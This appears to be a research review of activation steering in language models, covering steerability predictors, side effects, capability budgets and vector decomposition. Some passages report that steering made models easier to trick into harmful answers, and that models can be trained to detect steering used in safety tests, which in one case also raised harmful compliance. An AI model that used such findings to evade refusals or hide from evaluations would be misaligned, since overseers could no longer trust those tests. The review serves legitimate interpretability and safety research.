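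A dataset's average steerability also correlates more strongly across models than the variation in steerability between its questions. The correlation for that variation was only 0.47 between Llama and Qwen, so a dataset that gives erratic results in one model may be more consistent in another.

In open-ended text, how well steering works also depends on the kind of behaviour. In *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025), steering Llama 3.1 8B scored 90.8 for personality traits, compared with 87.9 for prompting. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting scored 88.7. The suggested reason is that a vector can strengthen a tendency the model already has, but is less able to supply the knowledge needed to imitate a specific person.

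### Predicting which datasets can be steered

In the master's thesis *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun (2025) studied what makes a dataset steerable by examining the activations used to compute the vector. The thesis extends a workshop paper by Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*. Both use Llama 2 7B Chat and 36 of the datasets from the earlier study. Each vector is computed from 250 questions, and its effect is measured on 500 others at a strength of 1.

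One predictor was directional agreement, the average cosine similarity between the steering vector v and the differences from the individual training questions. Agreement was higher in datasets where steering had larger effects and lower in datasets where steering moved more questions the wrong way. Both correlations were statistically significant.

When differences point in very different directions, averaging them cancels much of what they contain. The differences (3, 1) and (3, −1) average to (3, 0), which is nearly as long as either of them and points in a similar direction. The differences (1, 3) and (1, −3) are just as long as the first pair, but their average, (1, 0), is less than a third as long as either and about 72 degrees from both.

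In the most steerable datasets, the individual differences were typically about twice as long as the steering vector v, and in the least steerable they were more than four times as long. If all the differences in a dataset have the same length, their average cosine similarity with v is the length of v divided by that length. Ratios of 2 and 4 correspond to similarities of about 0.5 and 0.25, or angles of about 60 and 76 degrees, so even in the best datasets the vector is only a rough match for any single question. A strength of 1 also moves the activations less when v is short, which explains some of the weak effects but not why steering moves some questions in the wrong direction.

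The other predictor was how well the vector separates the two contrast sets. Braun measured how far each activation lies along v, and compared the gap between the two sets with the spread inside them:

d′ = |μ₊ − μ₋| / √((σ₊² + σ₋²)/2)

Here μ₊ and μ₋ are the average positions of the two sets along v, and σ₊ and σ₋ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 1 and −1 and both standard deviations are 0.5, d′ is 4. For bell-shaped distributions, a cut-off halfway between the averages would sort about 98% of the activations correctly. If both standard deviations are 2 instead, d′ is 1 and the same cut-off would sort about 69% correctly. Datasets with a higher d′ had larger steering effects and fewer questions that moved the wrong way.

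A model can still represent the behaviour when separation along v is low. In one dataset that was hard to steer, the two sets overlapped along v, but other linear classifiers separated them along different directions with little or no overlap. These directions might not steer any better, since AxBench found that probes detect concepts very well but steer badly.

Braun concludes that the main problem is the form of the edit. A constant shift can work well only if one direction suits most questions and they all need a similar distance. The lengths of the differences varied by a similar proportion in easy and hard datasets, so distance didn't explain why some were harder. In the hard datasets, no single direction suited most questions. Braun recommends more flexible edits for the behaviours in these datasets.

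Changing the format of the training prompts did not solve the problem. Braun computed vectors from the same questions in seven formats, which differed in whether they included an instruction, worked examples or a filled-in answer. The vectors were often quite different, with cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, but on average they steered about equally well. Depending on the format, steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on 29% to 43% of test questions. On individual datasets, this share ranged from 3% to 50%.

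The comparison also shows that agreement among the differences is not enough to make steering work, since formats with instructions produced much higher agreement than the plain format but did not steer better. This may be because every pair contained the same instructions, so the differences shared whatever the instructions added, whether or not it helped steering. Agreement may therefore be useful for comparing datasets in one format, but raising it may be a poor way to improve a vector. Braun acknowledges that the evidence is correlational and comes from one model and multiple-choice questions. The experiment also can't rule out that better questions would help, because all seven formats used the same ones.

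Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tested whether the logit lens can predict how well steering works. The logit lens applies the model's final scoring step directly to an activation from a middle layer, skipping the remaining layers. Billa measured how often this gave the correct next token. Across 24 concepts, each with two classes of answer, the best accuracy at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect in five models. For continents, the accuracy peaked at about 0.70, and steering Llama 8B raised the probability of the target answer by 0.77. For concepts related to odd and even numbers, the accuracy stayed below 0.05 and steering typically changed the probability by less than 0.01.

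If the logit lens fails, the concept may be missing from the activation, or it may be present in a form that the final scoring step can't use. To tell these cases apart, Billa trained a small neural network to convert activations into a usable form. On geography questions, Gemma 2 2B's activations gave the correct answer 28% of the time at the best layer without the network and 100% of the time with it. So the information was present, but a difference in means could not use it well.

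The predictor has been tested only on one-token answers, and it needs carefully matched concepts. Across five less closely matched types of task, its correlation with steerability was 0.18, which is not distinguishable from zero. Like directional agreement and d′, it predicts how a whole concept or dataset will respond, but not which inputs steering will fail on.

### The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis

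Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*, try to explain the failures on individual inputs. They keep the assumption that each concept has a fixed direction, but drop the assumption that the directions of unrelated concepts are perpendicular. A space with d dimensions has room for at most d mutually perpendicular directions, and a model probably represents many more concepts than that. Some of the directions must overlap, so steering toward one concept also affects others.

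The hypothesis describes the region around a single input. Imagine a space in which each point corresponds to one output of the model. The input currently leads to the point r, and a fluent answer that does show the concept is at r′. The straight line from r to r′ is the **axis**, and steering exactly along it would be ideal. Its direction is

v_d = r′ − r

This difference is a sum of contributions from many concepts, because two answers rarely differ in only one respect. Suppose v_d is (4, 0), the target concept contributes (3, 2) and all the other concepts together contribute (1, −2). The sideways parts, 2 and −2, must cancel because the total lies on the axis.

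A real steering vector is an average over other inputs, so it usually doesn't point exactly along the axis. Two vectors at the same angle to the axis can have different effects. For example, (4, 1) and (4, −1) both lie 14 degrees from the axis and move the activation equally far along it. But the first leans towards the target concept and the second towards the other concepts, so the first should bring out the target concept more easily.

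This example has only two sides to lean towards, but a real model has thousands of dimensions at right angles to the axis. Gao and colleagues summarise them with a **plane** at right angles to the axis. One of its two directions is the sideways part of the target concept, and the other is the main direction in which the sideways parts of the other concepts vary. The name "cylinder" comes from the combination of the axis and this plane.

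A steering vector can lean towards any angle in the plane. The angles at which it brings out the concept easily form the **sensitive sector**, like a slice of a round cake. To define it, Gao and colleagues write the sideways part of the steering vector as a mixture of the concepts' sideways parts, with weight β_c for the target and βᵢ for each of the others. The vector is in the sensitive sector if

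β_c > Σ βᵢ

Outside the sensitive sector, the other concepts dominate, and the target concept appears late or not at all. Each input has its own axis, plane and sector, so one fixed vector can fall inside the sensitive sector for one input and outside it for another.

If we know the axis, we can calculate how far a vector leans away from it, but not whether it leans into the sensitive sector, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same axis. Take three concepts with directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). An axis of (3, 4) could be 3 units of the first and 4 of the second, or 5 units of the third alone. Gao and colleagues prove that whenever there are more concepts than dimensions, many mixtures fit the same axis, and that we can't reliably determine the sector from the axis and the steering vector.

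### Evidence for the cylinder

To look for the structure in real models, the researchers trained vectors for one input at a time to make the model produce a chosen sentence that showed the concept. They trained vectors at 20 maximum lengths, from 0.1 to 2 times the length of v_d. They used the main direction in which these vectors varied as the cylinder's axis, and the next two directions as its plane. They then steered the model with vectors from all around the cylinder and measured the loss, which is low when the model is likely to produce the chosen sentence and unlikely to produce its original one.

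The loss depended on the angle in the plane, and the good and bad angles stayed mostly the same as the push along the axis grew. In one example from *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for LLM Steering* (Gao, 2026), a user asks for help with a crossword while the vector pushes towards C and C++ programming. Programming appears in the answer after a small push at some angles and only after a much larger one at others. For some inputs, though, a large enough push produced the concept at every angle.

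As a control, the researchers built cylinders from random directions in Gemma 2B. The average loss varied by 6.05 along the axis and 0.51 around the plane for the trained vectors, but by only 1.59 and 0.07 for the random directions, so the measuring procedure alone does not explain the structure. For the trained vectors, position along the axis mattered about 12 times as much as the angle around it, so the sectors seem to be a secondary influence in these averages.

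The axis and the plane captured 95% of the variation among the trained vectors, and the axis alone captured 79%. These figures are also less informative than they seem, because every training run started from a copy of v_d scaled by a factor of 0.1 to 2, so much of the variation along one line existed before training.

The remaining tests used ordinary steering vectors, such as the difference in means, on 100 concepts from AxBench. The researchers steered Gemma 2B and Llama 2 7B towards each concept, and a language model judged whether the answers showed the concept or had broken down into nonsense. When the researchers shrank the sideways part of the vector, both the concept and the nonsense appeared only at higher strengths. Removing the sideways part altogether gave the most stable text. These results fit the hypothesis, but the method requires knowing the axis for each test input. To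 find it, the researchers had to run the model on the same question with an added instruction to express the concept.

They also tested whether inputs with similar axes need similar steering strengths, as they should if the axis determines the outcome. For pairs of inputs steered towards the same concept, they compared the cosine similarity of the two axes with the difference between the strengths at which the concept first appeared. The correlation was −0.03 in Gemma 2B and 0.02 in the larger Qwen 2.5 14B, and neither was significant.

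The hypothesis predicts this, but other explanations do too. The strength at which a concept first appears is a noisy measurement, especially in answers cut off at 32 tokens, and noise would also weaken any correlation. The proof covers only predictions made from the axis and the steering vector, so it doesn't show that the outcome for an input is unpredictable in principle. An input's own activation contains more information, and a method that used it might still choose a better direction.

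These results are compatible with Braun's. Directional agreement predicts how well a vector works across a dataset, but the similarity of two axes did not predict how two inputs would respond. Gao and colleagues explain that when agreement is high, the vector is more likely to lie close to each input's axis, which improves the average. They expect d′ to be a weaker predictor because it reflects only the push along the axis, and they cite *What Can We Actually Steer?* as evidence that such estimates often fail.

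### Three explanations for a failure

A vector may fail on an input because it was **badly estimated**. In the experiments above, this is unlikely to be due to too few training examples, so adding more would probably not help. Braun computed vectors from random subsets of the training questions, and in most datasets 150 questions gave a vector with a cosine similarity above 0.95 to the one from 500. The extra questions barely changed the vector's direction, and in many datasets it still worked badly.

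A vector can also be wrong in a way that more examples of the same kind won't fix, for instance because it partly reflects the form of the answers. The results from the seven prompt formats partly support this. Their vectors mostly succeeded and failed on the same datasets, but agreed much less on individual questions. For some pairs of formats the correlation across questions was negative, so the questions that responded best to one vector tended to respond worst to the other. Many questions that a vector pushes the wrong way can therefore still be steered. But since no format was clearly better on average, changing the format mostly changed which questions failed.

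A vector may also seem to fail on an input because the model was already almost certain to show the behaviour, so its probability was **near its limit**. If the logit difference rises from 0 to 1, the probability of the intended answer, counting only the two options, goes from 50% to 73%. If it rises from 4 to 5, the probability goes from 98.2% to 99.3%. The logit difference rises by 1 in both cases, but a researcher who measured probabilities would see a large effect on the first input and almost none on the second. Tan and colleagues and Braun avoid this problem by measuring logits. Such a limit also can't explain wrong-way steering, because it can shrink an effect but not reverse it.

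The last explanation is that the **concept differs between inputs**, so they need different directions. We would then expect low directional agreement and the two clusters of steerability in the dataset on short-sightedness. But agreement would also be low if every input needed the same direction and the differences contained a lot of unrelated variation, such as the topic of each question. Braun found that the lengths of the differences formed a single cluster in every dataset, but this doesn't show that the inputs need the same direction, because two groups of differences can have the same lengths and point in different directions.

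The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis assumes that the target concept has the same direction in every input and that only the mixture of other concepts changes. Even under this assumption, the best push differs from one input to the next, so finding that two inputs need different pushes is not enough to show that the concept itself comes in several kinds. The evidence would be stronger if the differences fell into distinct groups, and if a vector computed from one group worked well on new inputs of the same kind and badly on the rest.

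## What else does steering change?

Even on inputs where steering works, it changes more than the intended behaviour. The text may become less fluent, the model may get worse at unrelated tasks, and other behaviours may change.

Loss of fluency is the easiest of these side effects to see. In *Beyond Multiple Choice*, Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian (2025) steered the topic, sentiment, toxicity and readability of written summaries. Steering controlled these properties, but at high strengths the models repeated themselves and invented facts. Prompting preserved the summaries' quality but gave weaker control. Combining a prompt with moderate steering gave the best balance between control and quality.

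How much ability a model loses when steered varies widely. In early tests by Panickssery and colleagues, which Braun reviews, vectors at strengths of 1 and −1 lowered scores on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, by only a couple of percentage points. But *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports that one method of steering towards honesty lowered Llama 3.3 70B's score on the same exam by 16 points. The method pushes activations that fall on the dishonest side of a boundary, which in this model included those from neutral text.

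The side effects of steering can also be small. In *VERS* (2026), one fixed vector shortened a model's answers to GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 45.8% and lowered accuracy by 0.82 points. But on the 322 questions that were harder for the model, a prompt asking for concise answers gave an accuracy 2.8 points higher than the vector did.

Steering can change other behaviours with little effect on ability. *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors* (2026) found that steering made models easier to trick into answering harmful requests but barely changed their scores on knowledge tests.

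### Why side effects grow with strength

Training teaches a model to predict the next token, and steering moves it away from the predictions it learned. Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, calculated the cost for a simplified model that has learned its training data perfectly. For each token z, they define M(z) as the average log-probability of z after texts with the concept, minus its average after texts without it. In this model, adding the difference in means at strength α raises the score of each token by αM(z), plus a constant that doesn't affect the probabilities. For small α, the model's average prediction error (its cross-entropy) rises by about

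½ Var(M) α²

where Var(M) is the variance of M over the tokens the unsteered model would produce, averaged over contexts. If M were the same for every token, all the scores would rise equally and nothing would change. The formula has no term in α alone because a perfectly trained model already has the lowest possible error, and the error curve is flat at its lowest point.

Suppose half the probability is on tokens with M = 1 and half on tokens with M = −1, so the variance is 1. Doubling a small strength then quadruples the increase in error. A strength of 0.1 raises the error by 0.005, and a strength of 0.2 raises it by 0.02.

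The error can't keep growing forever, because a transformer rescales each activation to a standard size before a layer reads it. Once αv is much larger than the original activation, the rescaled result is almost the same for every prompt, so the output stops depending on the prompt and the error levels off. The researchers measured the error of language models on a million tokens of web text, and found both the curve near zero and the levelling off in every model. At moderate strengths, the probabilities of most tokens rise and then fall, and tokens unrelated to the concept peak earlier than related ones. There may therefore be a range of strengths at which steering makes the concept more likely to appear in the output without collapsing the output onto a few words. With a vector for "evil" at a strength of 200, the most likely next tokens included "horrifying", "destruction" and "murderous".

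*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains the damage geometrically. It tracks two quantities for pairs of answers to the same question, one with the concept and one without. Preference is the log of the ratio between the two answers' probabilities, and utility is the log-odds of getting either answer. Suppose each answer starts with a probability of 0.3, and steering lowers the answer with the concept to 0.2 and the other to 0.02. Preference has risen, because the answer with the concept is now ten times as likely as the other, but utility has fallen, because the probability of getting either answer has dropped from 0.6 to 0.22.

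In Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, preference rose in proportion to steering strength at first, then levelled off. Utility was highest with almost no steering and fell as steering became stronger in either direction. Scaling up the weight changes from fine-tuning gave similar curves, so the trade-off isn't specific to activation steering.

Xu and colleagues suggest that later layers have only learned to handle activations from a limited region, and that steering far enough in a straight line moves activations outside it. They assume that utility declines with distance from this region, and curves based on that assumption fit their data well, but they did not measure the distance itself. *Curveball Steering* (2026) tested the idea on artificial data, where the region is known. Steered points moved further from the data as strength increased, especially where the region was strongly curved. A vector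 may also contain components unrelated to the concept, and a higher strength amplifies these as much as the concept itself.

### SteerScope and the trade-off with prompting

AxBench checked for only two side effects, poor fluency and failure to follow the instruction. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, October 2026) introduced a broader test called SteerScope. One of its 15 metrics is AxBench's grade for the concept, from 0 to 2. Three others measure how well steering carries over to other languages, how much training data it needs, and how much the choice of training examples matters.

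The remaining eleven metrics measure side effects:

- **Language and tasks:** fluency, relevance to the instruction, strict instruction following, knowledge (MMLU), language understanding and mathematics.
- **Safety and reliability:** truthfulness, two measures of social bias, how often attempts to elicit harmful answers succeed, and how often the model refuses harmless requests.

The researchers tested 19 activation methods and four baselines on Gemma 2 2B and 9B. The activation methods include most of those in the AxBench table above, plus newer ones. The baselines are two prompting methods and two fine-tuning methods. The main baseline, prompt steering, works like AxBench's prompting baseline. The 500 concepts are also similar to those in AxBench, though the more resource-intensive tests cover only 50 of them. All methods that edit a single layer use layer 20.

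The researchers combine the side effects into one composite score. For each of eleven metrics, they divide the steered model's loss relative to the unsteered model by the metric's range, then average the results. For example, a fall in fluency from 1.8 to 1.4 on a scale of 0 to 2 counts as 0.2, and a fall in MMLU accuracy from 55% to 50% counts as 0.05. If nothing else changes, the composite is 0.25/11, or about 0.02. Damage that a reader would easily notice can therefore produce a small composite score.

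On both models, the activation methods that expressed the concept more strongly than prompt steering also had higher composite scores. The strongest was A-PSR, a method from Heyman and Vandeputte that edits every layer and adjusts the strength at each token. It raised the concept score by 1.20 on the smaller model and 1.30 on the larger, with composite scores of 0.11 and 0.12. Prompt steering has no strength setting, so activation steering may still suit someone who wants a stronger effect and can accept the damage. Methods that train their edit generally had a better trade-off than methods that only average activations or pick out existing features.

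Side effects were often worse when the user wrote in a language other than English. The table shows changes from the unsteered Gemma 2 2B on 50 concepts, with every score out of 2. "Other" is the average for Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish.

| Method | Concept gained, English | Concept gained, other | Relevance lost, English | Relevance lost, other | Fluency lost, English | Fluency lost, other |
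|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt steering | 0.96 | 1.03 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| A-PSR | 1.31 | 1.34 | 0.48 | 0.58 | 0.07 | 0.05 |
| Vector trained with RePS | 0.92 | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.82 | 0.17 | 0.43 |
| HyperSteer | 0.79 | 0.80 | 0.34 | 0.72 | 0.16 | 0.45 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.68 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.56 | 0.21 | 0.40 |
| Difference in means | 0.31 | 0.31 | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.58 |

Steering with the difference in means conveyed the concept as well in the other languages as in English, but relevance and fluency fell more than twice as much. A test in English that measured only the concept would not have shown this.

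The comparison with prompting depends only slightly on how the eleven metrics are weighted. Yang and colleagues recalculated the composite score with a million random sets of weights. When the weights were nearly equal, no method beat prompt steering on both the concept and the side effects. When all sets of weights were equally likely, prompt steering remained unbeaten in 99.8% of draws on the smaller model and 99.9% on the larger. When most of the weight fell on a few metrics, these figures dropped to 88.6% and 92.1%. Someone who cares about only one or two abilities may therefore find a steering method that beats prompting.

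Changing the metrics' weights doesn't test the choice of metrics or the decision to average them. If a model starts refusing more requests of every kind, its score for resisting harmful requests improves and its score on harmless requests worsens, so the average may not change. The choice of concepts may also favour prompting, as in AxBench.

Some weak pushes improved the smaller model's MMLU score, and reversing the direction removed the gain or turned it into a loss. This suggests that some side effects come from a specific overlap between the concept and an ability rather than from general damage. It is consistent with the result from Taimeskhanov and colleagues, which is about average error over all text.

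### Forecasting which behaviours will shift

If side effects come from such overlaps, they may be predictable. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (August 2026), Ong, Sim and colleagues tried to predict them using 67 behaviours, including conciseness, thoroughness and the detection of harmful intent. They used Gemma 3 4B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, and computed each vector as a difference in means.

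They first measured how steering each behaviour affects all the others. They steered at five strengths, within a range where the text stayed coherent, on 96 prompts ranging from coding questions to borderline harmful requests. A language model scored every response from 1 to 4 on all 67 behaviours. They collected the results in a table they call the cross-effect matrix, whose entry M_ij is the slope of behaviour j's scores against the strength of vector i, averaged over the prompts. Each matrix required about 128,000 responses.

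Steering one behaviour had a statistically significant effect on another in 33% to 50% of pairs, or 22 to 33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20 to 0.25 points, whereas random directions changed scores by about 0.007. A single pattern accounted for about 64% of the variation in the effects across all pairs. Most vectors made the model either more expansive, with more explanation and initiative, or more terse. Length alone accounted for at most 19% of the effects.

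Researchers often check for side effects by calculating the cosine similarity between two steering vectors, assuming that similar vectors have similar effects. In this study, cosine similarity explained at most 19% of the variation in the effects, and its best variant explained 23%. A vector's similarity to the refusal direction also did not predict its effect on refusal, so a low similarity is not evidence that a vector is safe.

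Steering Gemma 3 4B to be more thorough made it disclose uncertainty more often, but steering it to disclose uncertainty made it less thorough. Among pairs with significant effects in both directions, 18% to 26% had opposite signs like this. Because similarity is the same in both directions, any measure of it would predict the wrong sign for one of the two effects in such a pair.

The researchers' forecaster treats the two behaviours differently. For the steered behaviour it uses the steering vector v. For the affected behaviour it uses a linear probe r, which predicts the behaviour's score from an activation four or five layers later. A matrix W, fitted by regression, predicts the later activation from the earlier one. The forecast is

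(Wv)·r

The forecast is the dot product of Wv and r. A positive value predicts that steering will strengthen the behaviour, and a negative value predicts that it will weaken it. Suppose v = (1, 0), r = (−1, 1), and W turns v into (0.5, 1). The forecast is then −0.5 + 1 = 0.5. Taking the dot product of v and r directly gives −1, the opposite prediction, because it ignores how the layers in between change the vector. Fitting W and the probes takes at most about 2,000 responses, all from the unsteered model.

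The researchers tested the forecaster by holding out one behaviour at a time and measuring the rank correlation between that behaviour's predicted and actual side effects. The table gives the range of correlations across the three models.

| Method | New steered behaviour | New affected behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.14–0.28 | 0.14–0.23 |
| Forecaster | 0.35–0.39 | 0.27–0.37 |
| Repeating the measurement | 0.83–0.91 | 0.79–0.89 |

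The forecaster is more accurate than cosine similarity but far less accurate than the measurements would allow. For the tenth of effects it predicted to be largest, it got the sign right in 68% to 78% of cases, compared with 50% to 58% for always guessing the more common sign. Ranking behaviours by how much they usually change was better at finding the largest effects, but that ranking requires the measured matrix. These results cover only the 37 to 46 behaviours that probes could recognise reliably. A second language model mostly agreed with the first one's scores, but human raters reproduced its ordering for only four of the 15 behaviours they checked. The forecaster can therefore suggest which behaviours to test before using a vector, but the tests are still necessary.

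### Steering within a capability budget

Another approach is to decide how much loss of ability is acceptable, then steer as strongly as that allows. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) uses the term "behaviour–capability frontier" for the strongest effect available at each level of loss. The November 2026 study applies the method of Panickssery and colleagues to seven behaviours in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

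Raj computed each vector from one set of questions and used a second set to choose the layer, looking only at the effect on the behaviour. Raj then considered strengths from −2 to 2 in steps of 0.5, and allowed only those that kept the loss within the budget on three protected tests: MMLU, the science questions of ARC-Challenge, and HellaSwag, a test of common sense. The budget applied to the largest loss in the 95% confidence interval, not to the estimated loss. With a budget of 3 points, an estimated loss of 2 points fails if the interval extends to a loss of 4. Raj picked the allowed strength with the largest effect and tested it on new questions, and did not adjust settings that failed there.

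Four models, seven behaviours and two directions give 56 cases. With a budget of 1 point, 32 cases had no useful steering setting. Of the settings for the other 24, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only nine also stayed within the budget. With a budget of 3 points, 40 of 55 settings met both conditions, and with 5 points, 43 of 56 did. The effect on behaviour almost always held on new questions, so settings failed mainly because they exceeded the budget on the protected tests.

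Some of the failures at 1 point may be statistical noise, as Raj acknowledges. The protected tests have between 1,172 and 1,500 questions each. If steering turns 2.5% of 1,500 answers from right to wrong and another 2.5% from wrong to right, accuracy doesn't change, but the confidence interval still extends to a loss of about 1.1 points.

Raj then tested the settings chosen under the 3-point budget on abilities that the budget did not protect. Accuracy on GSM8K fell by 10.24 points on average, and perplexity on Wikipedia text rose by 6.63%. These averages include the settings that had failed on new questions. With only 64 maths problems per setting, just 14 of the 56 losses on GSM8K were individually significant. But the average loss on GSM8K was still much larger than the 3-point budget, so passing the protected tests is weak evidence about other abilities.

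### What multiple-choice tests miss

In all three protected tests, the model chooses between given answers, while in GSM8K it writes a solution. Steering can do more damage to a written solution because it affects every token, whereas a multiple-choice test often needs only one prediction. If steering had a 1% chance of derailing the text at each token, the model would get through a one-token answer 99% of the time, but a 200-token answer only 13% of the time.

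*Towards Steering without Sacrifice* (2026) gives an extreme example of steering reducing accuracy. When researchers steered a small Gemma model towards various concepts, its accuracy fell from 54.0% to 41.5% on a shortened MMLU, and from 79.0% to 10.7% on a shortened GSM8K. A larger Qwen model, with 32 billion parameters, fell from 97.0% to 6.6% on GSM8K when steered, but only to 93.4% when prompted for the same concepts. Subtler damage may not affect the score. In *When Steering Shifts Discourse* (2026), steering had the intended effect but made the model's reasoning shallower.

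Multiple-choice tests can also be misleading about a vector's intended effect. *What Does Activation Steering Control?* (2026) tested published vectors from the method of Panickssery and colleagues on both multiple-choice questions and written answers. The refusal vector had a large effect on the choice between A and B but did not increase refusals in written answers. The sycophancy vector made written answers more sycophantic but had no positive effect on the multiple-choice questions.

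In Raj's study, steering worked in both formats for sycophancy but not for hallucination. On a scale from 0 to 4, written answers scored 1.86 for hallucination without steering and about 2.08 with steering in either direction, including the one meant to reduce it. In 12 of 288 comparisons, all with Llama 3.1 8B, at least one response was still going after 4,096 tokens, which a test of only the first token can't detect.

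### Can a model detect that it is being steered?

Researchers also use steering in safety tests, to see how a model behaves when they change its internal state. They usually assume that the model can't detect the change. If it could, the detection itself might affect its behavior.

Rivera and Africa (2025) showed in *Steering Awareness* that models can learn to detect steering. They fine-tuned seven models on 500 concepts to report whether a vector had been added to the last token of the prompt, and which concept it stood for. They also included prompts with no vector and prompts with random noise, so that a model couldn't succeed by always reporting steering. On 121 new concepts, the best model, Qwen 2.5 32B, detected 95.5% of the vectors, up from 7.9% before the training, and named the concept for 71.2%, with no false alarms. Two of the seven models detected half of the vectors or fewer.

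The models had learned to recognise particular directions rather than interference in general. Gemma 2 9B detected 64% to 96% of vectors from methods whose directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.7 or higher with the difference in means it was trained on. It detected at most 9% of vectors from methods with similarities below 0.3.

Detecting a vector did not help the models resist it. When Rivera and Africa steered Gemma towards wrong answers to factual questions, they succeeded 39.6% of the time after the training, up from 14.1% before. One reason is that the original models often wrote nonsense under strong steering, while the trained ones stayed fluent and gave the wrong answer. The training also reduced Gemma's accuracy on GSM8K from 82.8% to 13.0%, and Qwen 2.5 32B complied with 23% of harmful requests even without steering, up from 1%.

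Whether models can detect steering without such training is less clear. *A mechanistic study of language model introspection* (2026) traces reports of added vectors to a small set of attention heads found in three model families. But a model may report steering without detecting it. *Introspection Fine-Tuning (IFT)* (2026) found that adding a vector made small models more likely to answer "Yes" in general, and that this fully explained their apparent success at detection. In *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026), models could not reliably distinguish an edit to their activations from a prompt that told them to be obsessed with a topic.

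*All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) tested a vector for pain. The vector changed the model's behaviour, and the model could be trained to name the state without error. Without that training, it reported pain more often than under matched control conditions in only one case, by 2.2 percentage points.

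## What does a steering vector contain?

Some side effects of steering come from the vector. A difference in means contains everything that differs on average between the two contrast sets, so it can include topic, length or tone as well as the concept. Adding the vector pushes the model towards all of these.

Suppose researchers want a vector for politeness. In a space with two entries, politeness adds (2, 0) to a text's activation, and being about cooking adds (0, 5). If 90% of the polite texts are about cooking but only 50% of the others are, the difference in means is

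v = (2, 0) + (0.9 − 0.5) × (0, 5) = (2, 2)

The vector includes as much cooking as politeness. Collecting more texts from the same sources won't remove the cooking part, because the new texts will have the same imbalance. A systematic difference like this is called a **confound**. **Noise**, by contrast, comes from chance differences between the sets and shrinks as the sets grow.

Panickssery and colleagues paired two answers to the same question, so that the question's topic cancels out. But the answers may still differ in length or tone, and many contrast sets have no pairs.

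### Filtering with sparse features

One way to remove noise from a steering vector is to split activations into features with a sparse autoencoder and discard most of the features. Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2025) do this in *Denoising Concept Vectors with Sparse Autoencoders for Improved Language Model Steering*. They average each feature's value over each contrast set and keep the k features whose averages differ most between the sets. They then set the other features to zero, rebuild the activations and compute the steering vector from those.

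The new difference in means is

v = Σ (mean₊(aⱼ) − mean₋(aⱼ)) dⱼ

Here aⱼ is the value of feature j, dⱼ is its direction, and the sum covers only the k features kept. The method also adds back the part of each activation that the autoencoder failed to rebuild. The discarded features had the smallest differences in average between the sets, so they contributed little to the original vector. In the politeness example, a cooking feature would differ a lot between the sets, so the filter would keep it. The method can therefore remove noise spread over thousands of features, but not a strong confound.

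Zhao and colleagues tested the filter on six behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B, with 50 prompts each. They measured how much steering raised the share of responses that showed the behaviour. With the best of four values of k, filtering improved difference-in-means vectors for five behaviours. For sycophancy, for example, the increase went from 16 to 26 percentage points. But this is weak evidence that the filter helps, because a single prompt changes the result by two points and the best k varied between behaviours. With the same k for all six, filtering changed the average result by between −0.7 and +3.7 points. For vectors from linear probes, filtering made the average worse at every value of k.

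In *Behavior Is Not Representation*, Shukla found that the feature whose label matches a concept hardly ever stands out in that concept's steering vector, which weakens the case for another option, keeping only that feature. Shukla decomposed vectors for 950 concepts, using four steering methods and five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The matching feature was among the top 20 in at most 0.4% of cases, not significantly better than chance. The vectors may work through other directions, or the labels may describe the features poorly.

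### Taking a vector apart and reading the pieces

Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026), in *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, avoid general-purpose features by training a small autoencoder on differences between activations from the two contrast sets. They record an activation for every response token in both sets. For each activation from texts with the concept, they find the most similar activation from the other set and subtract it. This should cancel the token's own contribution and leave the effect of its context.

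The autoencoder has only 16 features, about four of which are active for each difference. It has no constant term, and its feature values can't be negative, so it can only rebuild a difference by adding up feature directions. These 16 directions are candidate components of the steering vector.

The directions have no labels, so Hiramatsu and colleagues interpret each one by steering the model with it while the model answers ten everyday instructions. GPT-5.4 compares these answers with unsteered ones and describes what changed. A smaller model then scores how well the description fits the steered answers to 128 other instructions. The researchers keep the directions that are relevant to the concept, match their descriptions and don't duplicate each other.

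In one test, the contrast sets were biomedical questions with answers and ordinary instructions with responses. Steering Qwen 2.5 7B with the difference in means led some answers to immune signalling, some to mouse studies and others to fuel consumption in heavy traffic. The four directions that passed the filter had narrower effects, steering answers towards cell signalling, medical treatment, research findings and disease. These are parts of biomedicine rather than confounds, so which to keep depends on what the user wants. In another test, a vector meant to represent unsafe text also included directions for declining requests, which worked against its intended effect.

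The researchers measured how narrow each direction was by having a language model name the main concept that steering had added to each of 128 answers. They converted these names into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent meaning, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. A high average means that the vector adds much the same concept regardless of the instruction. The last two columns of the table show averages over the directions that the researchers kept.

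| Contrast sets | Model and layer | Difference in means | Sparse autoencoder | Singular vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biomedical | Qwen, layer 13 | 0.185 | 0.331 | 0.396 |
| Biomedical | Qwen, layer 20 | 0.205 | 0.329 | 0.452 |
| Biomedical | Llama, layer 15 | 0.176 | 0.455 | 0.554 |
| Biomedical | Llama, layer 23 | 0.143 | 0.406 | 0.325 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, layer 13 | 0.504 | 0.438 | 0.384 |
| Unsafe | Qwen, layer 20 | 0.241 | 0.423 | 0.446 |
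| Unsafe | Llama, layer 15 | 0.193 | 0.551 | 0.373 |
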